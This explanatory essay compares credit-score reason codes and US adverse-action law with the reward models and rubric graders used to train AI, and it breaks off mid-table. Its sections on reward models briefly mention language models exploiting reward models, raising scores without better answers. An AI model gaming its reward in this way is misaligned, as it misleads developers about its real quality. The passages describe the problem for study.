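# What credit scoring reason codes teach about auditing the reward signals used to train AI

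## Credit scores, reward models and what each is for

A credit score is a number used to predict how a person will handle borrowed money. A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers so that training can push the system towards higher-scoring ones. Both reduce a judgement to a single number that comes without an explanation, and a good deal depends on that number. US law and bank supervision have dealt with this problem in lending for decades. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main reasons, and banks have their scoring models tested by people who did not build them. How well these practices have served borrowers, banks and regulators can help us judge what similar practices could do for reward models.

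### Credit scores and scorecards

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the US agency that oversees consumer lending. According to the CFPB's *What is a credit score?*, a scoring model calculates the score from a person's credit reports, the files that credit bureaus keep on borrowing and repayment. Typical inputs include payment history, current debt, the age and number of accounts, the share of available credit in use, and any foreclosure or debt collection. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score usually makes approval easier and the interest rate lower. Landlords and insurers use scores too. Each person has more than one score, because the result depends on the model, the source of the data and the day of the calculation.

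Credit scoring models predict a particular event over a particular period, both chosen by the people who build them, so "how likely a person is to repay" describes their predictions only loosely. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes two commercial scores that differ in the event they predict. The TransRisk Score predicts whether at least one of a person's existing accounts will become seriously delinquent, while VantageScore predicts whether an account picked at random from the person's file will do so.

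To build such a model, an analyst takes credit records from two dates, usually 18 to 24 months apart, and uses the earlier records to predict how people had repaid by the later date. The US central bank built one for the report with records from June 2003 and December 2004. It classed an account as "bad" if the borrower fell 90 days or more behind, or if the debt ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off (when the lender writes the debt off as a loss). It classed a person as bad if they had even one bad account. It left out people whose record was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, such as those who had been 60 days late. That left 200,437 of the 232,467 people who had both commercial scores. The study is old, and some lenders now use machine-learning models that are much harder to interpret, but the basic method is still to fit a score to later repayment.

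A scorecard is the table of points behind a traditional credit score. It divides each characteristic, such as the time since a person opened their oldest account, into ranges called attributes. Each attribute is worth a number of points, and the score is their sum. In an invented example, an oldest account of one or two years earns 10 points, three to seven years earns 25, and eight or more earns 40. Using less than 30% of one's credit limit earns 45 points, and using 30% or more earns 15. Someone with a four-year-old account and cards near their limits gets 25 + 15 = 40 points out of a possible 85. Anyone with the table can see that this person lost 15 points for account age and 30 for credit use.

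Real scorecards draw on far more material. The Federal Reserve chose from 312 characteristics. Its procedure divided a characteristic into ranges only where people on either side of the cut had repaid at significantly different rates. It also required the relationship to run in one direction, so a score could not rise with the age of an account up to a point and then fall. The Federal Reserve built separate scorecards for three groups: people with two or fewer accounts, people with more accounts and a serious blemish on file, and people with more accounts and a clean file. (Model builders call both the group and its table a "scorecard".) The ranges differed between groups, so the same fact could count differently for two applicants.

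This process produces a score, reason codes and a validation report, which reach different readers. The score goes to the lender, and consumers can usually get theirs free. The reason codes that accompany it are short standard statements of the factors that lowered the score, such as "balances too high relative to limits". The lender can draw on them when it writes to an applicant it has refused. In the validation report, people independent of the model's builders assess whether the model is sound and fit for its use. The report ordinarily stays within the bank, where managers and government examiners can read it. In *Credit scoring*, a statement to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Federal Reserve, Braunstein (2010) described examinations of scoring systems for both fair lending and safety and soundness. A refused applicant therefore learns something about one decision but not whether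 the model is sound.

### How a reward model works

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly but not to answer questions well. They then train it further to improve its answers, and for several years the reward model was central to that further training.

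Training a reward model begins with comparisons. In the usual process, described in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers give raters guidelines on what to value, often a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the rater has to weigh all of these in one choice. A language model can also do the marking instead of a person.

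The developer then trains the reward model on these choices. It is usually a language model itself, adapted so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the common training objective, known as the Bradley-Terry loss after two statisticians who studied paired comparisons in the 1950s:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) )

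Here x is the prompt, y+ is the answer the rater preferred, y− is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to the score of y+ minus the score of y− gives a probability that a rater would prefer y+. The loss falls as that probability rises. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss across many thousands of comparisons.

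Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the gradient on the scores would be almost three times as large. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is about 0.05, and further training on this pair changes the scores very little.

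The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would produce the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing on its own. A lender can look up how many borrowers with a credit score of 640 went on to default, but there is no equivalent table for a reward of 1.5.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and with human comparisons at the start the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual goal in a form that amounts to this:

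maximise: average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the language model's output has drifted from where it started, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model approximates human judgement, and training too hard against it can raise the score without improving the answers.

Users of the finished system never interact with the reward model, and Christian and colleagues observe that developers typically treat it as a disposable intermediary. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.) A reward model of this kind computes its score through billions of internal weights, with no table of points to consult. Its scores, as He and colleagues point out, can show which of two answers the model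 favours but not which features of the answers made the difference.

### Other training signals

A training signal is any score or judgement used to reward or penalise an AI system's outputs during training. Reward models are one kind, and other kinds have become at least as important.

The simplest reward signal is an automatic check. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a course lecture, gives two examples. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if a program finds the answer 77 in its reply. A model asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers earns the reward if the code runs and gives 55 for the tenth. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who can check whether an answer is correct must still decide what to reward and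 by how much. The developer may also care about style, consistency or length, and the paper cites recent systems that take these into account.

For tasks that have no answer to check, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. A model grades the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. Shan and Shao write it as r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where cₖ is a criterion, s the grade on it and wₖ its weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives a weight of 0.5 to stating the maximum dose, 0.3 to warning about alcohol and 0.2 to being easy to follow. A clear answer that gives the dose but omits the alcohol warning earns 0.7. A scorecard uses the same arithmetic, and it is just as easy to see here where the missing 0.3 went. The grades don't show how the model decided that a criterion was met, though, and the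 whole reward depends on how well it grades.

An AI judge can also work without a rubric. Developers often call such a judge a generative reward model, because it produces its assessment as text rather than just a number. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese developer, the model being trained is also the judge, and it learns to assess answers while learning to write them.

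Developers rarely publish the share of training that each signal accounts for, so the evidence of how common each one is is qualitative. That evidence is fairly strong for automatic checks. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, on an openly released 2025 model, calls training with verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for improving performance at this stage. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the firms that supply them with training tasks. Code and mathematics tasks were the most plentiful, and the typical grader was either a software test or a language model judging against a rubric.

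Conventional reward models are less central to AI training than they were. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects podcast reviewing the published methods of leading open models, the researcher Nathan Lambert said that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* drops them entirely, using rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and a generative judge with rubrics for the rest. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes deliberately combining three kinds of reward. Rules are precise and interpretable but cover only what a rule can express. Conventional reward models produce steady scores efficiently but are easier for the language model to exploit. Generative judges are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. Timbers noted in the podcast that Nvidia's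 Nemotron 3 Super kept a traditional human-feedback stage and gained a lot from it, and he suspected that fashion explains some of the move away from reward models.

These accounts come mostly from companies that publish their methods, many of them Chinese, and the most capable US systems may differ. Still, all three of the 2026 technical reports describe combining automatic checks with AI judges, so "the reward" for a current model is usually several kinds of signal. These signals differ in how much they explain. A failed software test points to the fault, and a rubric shows which criterion the answer lost marks on, but a conventional reward model gives only a score.

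### The two kinds of score compared

A credit score rates a named person who has applied for something and may be refused, while a reward rates a piece of text written by a language model, so there is no applicant who needs an explanation. The reward affects people later, through the behavior the model learns in training, and the effects are spread thinly across perhaps millions of users.

Credit scores and reward models also differ in how well they can be checked later. A lender learns within a couple of years whether its borrowers repaid. It doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid that loan, although for many of them credit bureau records show how they handled other debts. A reward model's score usually has no later outcome to check it against. A developer who doubts a score can ask more raters, or better qualified ones, but their answers are also judgements. Automatic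 checks, such as software tests, come closer to an observed outcome, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions can pass the same tests and that some are better designed than others.

| | Credit score | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A person's credit record, to predict serious delinquency | One answer to one prompt, to predict which answer a rater would prefer |
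| Whom it affects | The applicant, directly | Nobody directly; later, the users of the trained system |
| Who could receive reasons | The refused applicant, the lender, bank examiners | The developer, outside auditors, regulators |
| Whether anyone observes the true outcome | Yes for loans the lender makes, usually within two years; no for loans it refuses | Usually not; only further judgements by people or models |

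## What the law makes lenders say when they refuse credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, requires US lenders to explain a refusal. According to Democracy Forward's *Challenging CFPB’s Dismantling of Longstanding Fair Lending Protections*, it was the first law to prohibit lending discrimination by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added the requirement to give reasons and extended the ban to other grounds, including race, religion, national origin and age.

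### The adverse action notice

Congress left the details to Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board administered until the CFPB took it over in 2011. Section 1002.9 requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit or worsens the terms. For a new application, the lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers.

A lender may either state its reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it revised the sample forms. Applicants who are told only of this right have 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions. Some refused applicants never ask, so they never see a reason.

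The reasons must be specific and must be the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the refusal. A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, since either statement could be true of everyone it refused.

The duty also covers more than formal refusals. A lender that closes a customer's account or worsens its terms must generally give that customer a notice, unless it is making the same change to all or nearly all accounts of that kind. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, gives the example of a person who asks about a mortgage and is told that the lender would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy. The lender has refused an application, even if the person thought they were only enquiring.

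The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) lists several purposes for these notices. Having to explain each decision should deter lenders from discriminating and make discrimination easier to find. The notices should also tell applicants why the lender refused them, so that they can improve their credit standing and correct any mistakes the lender made.

A short list of factors helps applicants correct mistakes more than it helps them improve their chances or detect discrimination. To correct a mistake, an applicant mainly needs to know which fact the lender relied on. If the list includes "bankruptcy", an applicant who has never been bankrupt knows that something is wrong. To improve their chances, applicants also need to know which way a factor counted and how large a change would be enough. Discrimination is even harder to detect from one letter, because it usually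 shows only when someone compares the treatment of many applicants.

### What counts as a reason

The commentary's central rule is that the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone based on a credit scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. For example, if the system ignores length of employment, the lender cannot give that as a reason, even if it would sound sensible to the applicant.

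A lender must disclose every principal reason for a refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which the notice must include if the age of the applicant's car was a main cause of the refusal.

Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. This is in slight tension with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. The commentary doesn't say how much a factor must count to be "principal". With a scorecard of ten characteristics, three or four will often account for most of the lost points. A model with several hundred inputs may spread the loss over dozens of them, in which case the choice of four depends heavily on how the lender groups and ranks the inputs. The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing.

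The lender also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". Most people will guess that their residence was too short, but they may not know how to read a reason such as "number of accounts", since an applicant could have too many or too few. Someone who guesses wrong could open a new account and make matters worse.

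Many lenders combine a score with a human decision, and the reasons they give must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600, approves anyone above 680 and sends the rest to a loan officer. If an applicant scores 580, the lender must give reasons drawn from the score. If the officer refuses an applicant who scores 640, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. Some lenders also refuse applicants automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must disclose that fact.

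The commentary also bars lenders from giving "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal merely because some item was missing, if they had enough information to decide.

These rules are fairly strict about whether a notice describes the decision correctly, but they don't require the decision to be a good one. A lender that scores the age of a car complies with section 1002.9 by naming that factor, even if it predicts nothing. Discrimination law and model validation address whether the factor belongs in the model.

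### The checklist of sample reasons

Regulation B comes with sample notices, which lenders may copy or adapt. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains ten forms. Lenders can use four of them to notify applicants of an adverse action and the reasons for it, and a fifth to tell applicants that they may ask for the reasons. The forms include a checklist of the reasons lenders most commonly consider, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a space for other reasons.

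A checklist could go wrong because ticking a printed phrase is easier than writing a new one, which takes staff time and probably legal review. The printed phrase also looks safe because a regulator published it. This may not matter much with a traditional scorecard, since the phrases describe the kinds of facts that scorecards use. But when a model draws on unusual data, somebody has to match each input to a phrase, and the nearest stock phrase will often be close enough to seem right.

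Under Appendix C of the regulation, a lender whose actual reasons are not on the form does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". It must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the true reason. This applies even when the difference is small. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks and other deposit-taking institutions should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the broader phrase might collect references from shops or finance companies, which the lender would ignore.

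### The separate list under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A refused applicant often receives a second list of factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which governs credit reports and the businesses that compile and use them. A lender that relies on a credit score from such a report when refusing someone must disclose the score and its "key factors", which the act defines as all the relevant reasons that lowered the score, in order of their effect on it. The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit.

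*Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, stresses that the two laws serve different purposes. ECOA's notice duty applies to creditors, while the FCRA's also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report.

The key factors that explain a credit score may differ from the principal reasons for a lender's decision. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 690, held down mainly by high card balances. The lender accepts that score but refuses the loan because the applicant started a new job last month. The key factor is the card balances, while the principal reason is the short time in the job. An applicant who saw only the key factors might spend a year paying down card balances that didn't cause the refusal. The CFPB's commentary therefore warns that disclosing the key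 factors does not satisfy ECOA. Stating that the lender used a credit report does not satisfy it either. If late payments in the report caused the refusal, the notice must cite them.

The same fact can also give an applicant different rights depending on where the lender found it. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so the applicant knows where to dispute an error.

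### The circulars on complex models

In Circular 2022-03, issued on May 26, 2022, the CFPB said that the duty to give reasons applied to all credit decisions, whatever the technology, including those made by machine learning models too complicated for the lender to explain. In effect, lenders could not lawfully use such models to refuse people.

Circular 2023-03 followed on September 19, 2023, and dealt with the checklist. The CFPB gave examples of how specific it expected lenders to be. If a lender relied on a model to refuse someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicted income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would likely need to name the type of shop,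 its location or the goods bought.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of other documents withdrawn the same day, including a 2022 advisory opinion on notices to existing customers.

The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were statements of policy, addressed to the agencies that enforce the law, and created no legal obligations of their own. Their main points came from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, all of which still apply. Those texts include both the "age of automobile" example and the warning against ticking the closest factor. A lender that uses a neural network to refuse credit must still give specific and accurate reasons, just as one that uses a scorecard must.

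Lenders did lose the worked examples. The regulation does not settle whether "purchasing history" is specific enough, and there is no longer CFPB guidance against using the phrase. The withdrawal probably also made lenders expect less CFPB enforcement on such points. But other federal regulators, state attorneys general and applicants can also enforce ECOA. Two refused applicants had sued for damages in the case where Tate, a federal appeals judge, set out the duty to give specific reasons.

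### The 2026 rule on discriminatory effects

For decades, lenders could violate Regulation B without meaning to discriminate. Under its "effects test", also known as disparate impact, a practice that treated everyone alike on paper could still be illegal if it harmed one group more and the lender could not justify it. Regulators applied the test through statistical analysis of lending to weed out unintended bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

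The CFPB (2026) removed the test in a final rule that it published on April 22, 2026 and that took effect on July 21. It argues that ECOA prohibits intentional discrimination but does not authorize liability for effects alone. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that nobody in charge of the regulation had taken this position in nearly 50 years. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

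The rule leaves the duty to give reasons unchanged but makes those reasons less useful against discrimination. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the Federal Reserve had warned about rent and employment records, which can act as proxies in unfair lending. Suppose a lender truthfully cites rental history in its notices, and a regulator finds that this factor excludes far more Black applicants than white ones with similar repayment records. Before July 2026, the regulator could have used Regulation B to make the lender justify the factor. It now needs either evidence that the lender intended to discriminate or another law.

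State law may supply one. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026 by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, maintains that protections against disparate impact remain enforceable and that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington. They argue that ECOA itself permits claims about effects, so the CFPB had no power to remove them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reported that the plaintiffs had not asked the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to run until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme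 Court may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

The second suit began on October 29, 2026, in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers are challenging all three parts of the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. As of early December 2026, the amended regulation remains in force.

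### Colorado and the European Union

ECOA's duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Some newer laws specifically target automated decisions. Colorado passed one in 2024 and has since amended it, and lenders will have to follow the amended version when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The 2024 version covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, including decisions about loans. After an adverse decision, the business would have had to disclose its principal reasons, how far and in what way the AI system contributed, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where feasible. These terms show what legislators thought a list of principal reasons lacked, above all the source of the data, which a person needs to trace an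 error.

In the European Union, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

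The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A refused borrower could then learn that two more years at the same address would have brought approval, whereas a US notice could list only "length of residence".

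The European right is narrower in other ways. A person has to ask for the information, and the right covers only automated decisions, while ECOA also covers decisions made by loan officers. EU law doesn't set a list of principal reasons, so companies have more freedom in how they explain their decisions, and the explanations may be harder to compare.

The court also addressed trade secrets, which scoring companies often cite when they decline to explain a model. A company that claims this protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

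## How a credit score is turned into a list of reasons

To explain a refusal, a lender has to turn one number into a short list of factors. A factor can only have lowered the score relative to some other value it might have had, so the lender has to choose what to compare the applicant with. With a traditional scorecard, this is the main choice. A lender using a machine-learned score also has to decide which inputs to treat as one factor and how to divide an effect that several inputs produce jointly.

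### One refusal, worked by scorecard

Suppose a scorecard has four characteristics and a pass mark of 260. An applicant earns 110 points for payment history, 60 for utilisation (the share of available credit in use), 40 for length of credit history and 30 for enquiries (recent requests by lenders to see the person's credit report). The total is 240, so the lender refuses the application.

The CFPB's commentary offers two example methods for choosing the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. With invented averages, the results are:

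| | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 130 | 20 | 135 | 25 |
| Utilisation | 60 | 65 | 5 | 95 | 35 |
| Length of history | 40 | 35 | −5 | 60 | 20 |
| Enquiries | 30 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 240 | 262 | 22 | 330 | 90 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant fell short most on payment history, followed by utilisation and then enquiries. Length of history can't be a reason in this comparison, because the applicant did better on it than the typical person who just passed. Compared with all applicants, the applicant fell short most on utilisation, followed by payment history and then length of history.

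Both lists are arithmetically correct, and each uses a method that the commentary endorses. If the lender gives three reasons, the different order may not matter much, but the different third reason does. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" will probably conclude that they can only wait, while one who reads "enquiries" may stop applying for new cards.

Neither list shows the applicant how close they came to approval. They were 20 points short, and matching the near-pass average on payment history would add exactly 20 points, while matching it on utilisation would add only 5. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither method compares the applicant with the boundary between approval and refusal. They add that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

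Another method compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with the maximum possible. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) uses this method, called "points below maximum", to produce reason codes from neural networks. If the four maximums here were 180, 110, 100 and 45, the shortfalls would be 70, 50, 60 and 15, and length of history would move up to second. Characteristics that can earn many points tend to rank high under this method, because most people are far below the maximum.

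The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but does not define the phrase. The points-below-maximum method would probably qualify here because it picks the same three factors as the comparison with all applicants. The results would look less similar if the lender gave only two reasons.

### Dividing a machine-learned score among its inputs

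A scorecard adds up points, so a low score for utilisation lowers the total by the same amount whatever the rest of the record looks like. In many machine-learned models, the amount an applicant loses for high utilisation depends on the other inputs. High utilisation might matter a great deal for someone with a short credit history and very little for someone with a long one.

An attribution method divides a model's score among its inputs. Nair, Feng and colleagues describe one for credit refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They worked in the model risk group of the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

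The method starts with a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose p is above a threshold. The method uses the log-odds of default, f = ln(p / (1 − p)), because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. A higher f means a riskier applicant.

The lender then chooses a reference profile, a real or constructed applicant whom it would approve. The method divides the gap between the two log-odds among the K factors:

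f(applicant) − f(reference) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K

To find the shares, start from the reference profile and switch the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, noting how much f changes at each step. The changes add up to the whole gap. But the change at a factor's turn can depend on which factors have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. The share of factor k is:

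E_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of factors that leaves out k, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. f(S) is the log-odds for a hybrid record that has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference values for everything else. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With three factors, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one factor, and 1/3 when S contains both of the other factors.

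This method is called baseline Shapley attribution, and the baseline is the reference profile. Lloyd Shapley proposed the averaging rule in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players, and he proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of desirable conditions. With an additive scorecard, the calculation reduces to subtraction, as in the example above. Otherwise, it takes 2^K evaluations of the model for K factors, which is about a thousand for ten and a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider even twenty manageable.

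They tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten inputs and a threshold of 25%. The reference profile had a predicted default risk of 1.6% and one refused applicant had 29.4%, a gap of 3.24 in log-odds. The age of the applicant's oldest account contributed 1.93 of this, or about 60%, and enquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, or 31%. No other input contributed more than 6%, so the notice would be easy to write.

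### Grouping inputs into factors that a lender can state

A machine-learned model often has several inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Another refused applicant in the same simulation had a predicted risk of 86% and a record of missed payments. Three of the ten inputs measured late payment: two counts of overdue accounts, with 31% and 17% shares of the gap, and the total amount overdue, with 29%. The age of the oldest account had a 27% share. A notice that gave the top two reasons would have mentioned late payment twice and left out account age.

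Nair and colleagues then treated the three late-payment inputs as a single factor, switching all three together. Late payment accounted for 76% of the gap and account age for 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted slightly in the applicant's favour. A notice with two reasons would now list both late payment and account age.

Grouping related inputs also avoids impossible records. Switching the inputs one at a time would create some hybrids with four overdue accounts but no money overdue. The model's training data would contain no such records, so its predictions for them are unreliable.

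However, a group can be too broad to state as a reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups a person's card balance, credit limit and utilisation, because any two of them determine the third. A large share for this group does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender still has to choose how to word the reason, with little help from the attribution. Computing a separate share for each member does not settle the matter, because those shares generally don't add up to the group's share.

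### Choosing the reference profile

The formula works with any reference profile, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of using values at or near the best possible, but suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable.

They also consider using the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant as the reference. This would help with recourse, meaning a change that a refused applicant can make to reverse the decision. But the lender has only estimated where the boundary lies, and each applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. A variant uses the closest point that the applicant could reach by changing only the things that are easiest to change.

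Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026) favour comparing the applicant with a profile near the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, so they think the comparison should be with what approval required. One of the commentary's two methods supports them. The reference profile that Nair and colleagues used in the simulation had a risk of 1.6%, far below the 25% threshold. Shanklin and colleagues' argument counts against that choice, because an applicant compared with such a strong profile may seem deficient in ways that many approved borrowers share.

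Even a rule to compare applicants with people near the pass mark leaves room for choice, as Sudjianto and Burakov found. They simulated credit records and a lender that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. One group was chosen at random, and the other contained the people whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

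In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than errors in the model did. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for about 7%, and refitting the model with other software changed it for 3% to 6%.

One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, but few had been so late with a payment. Compared with this group, late payment contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, card use contributed almost nothing, and other factors offset part of the late payment's effect. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them,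 card use contributed 1.14 and late payment 0.61.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large. Still, the same model scored the same record both times, and each comparison was with people who had narrowly passed. One notice would list late payment first and the other card use.

### Weight of evidence

The same applicant shows how an accurate attribution can mislead. Their oldest account was more than 24 years old, while the average in the random group was under seven years. Length of history was still the second-largest reason, contributing 0.40 to the gap. The simulation deliberately included an odd rule that a short history lowered risk for people with high utilisation. A notice listing "length of credit history" would have been accurate, but the applicant would surely have thought it meant that 24 years was too short.

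Sudjianto and Burakov propose a measure that could help an analyst notice such cases. Traditional scorecards use a quantity called weight of evidence. For a given range of a characteristic, it is the logarithm of the share of defaulters in that range divided by the share of non-defaulters in it. Everyone in the range gets the same value. The new version, conditional weight of evidence, depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

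W_j = (log-odds of default given the whole record) − (log-odds of default given the record without characteristic j)

Suppose an applicant's estimated risk of default is 10% based on everything in the record except card use, and 20% once card use is included. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so card use adds ln(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. For the applicant with the 24-year-old account, length of history added only 0.04 units, compared with 1.05 for card use and 2.01 for late payment. These figures do not depend on which passing applicants are chosen for comparison.

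Conditional evidence measures how much a characteristic adds to a prediction of default. Sudjianto and Burakov say it is not itself a reason for a refusal, because the notice has to explain the score. If two inputs record the same late payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both have zero conditional evidence even though the late payment may have caused the refusal.

The measure also depends on which population it is calculated from. Lenders usually have to use only approved borrowers, and in the simulation this changed the evidence for refused applicants by an average of 0.54 units for card use and 0.74 for late payment. Lenders could reasonably use the measure to check a candidate reason, but they would still have to choose a comparison.

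### Factors that act together

After a lender has chosen the reference profile, it must still decide how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

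Baseline Shapley attribution assigns 2 each to short history and high utilisation. In half of the orders, history switches first and adds nothing, then utilisation adds the full 4. In the other half, their roles are reversed.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
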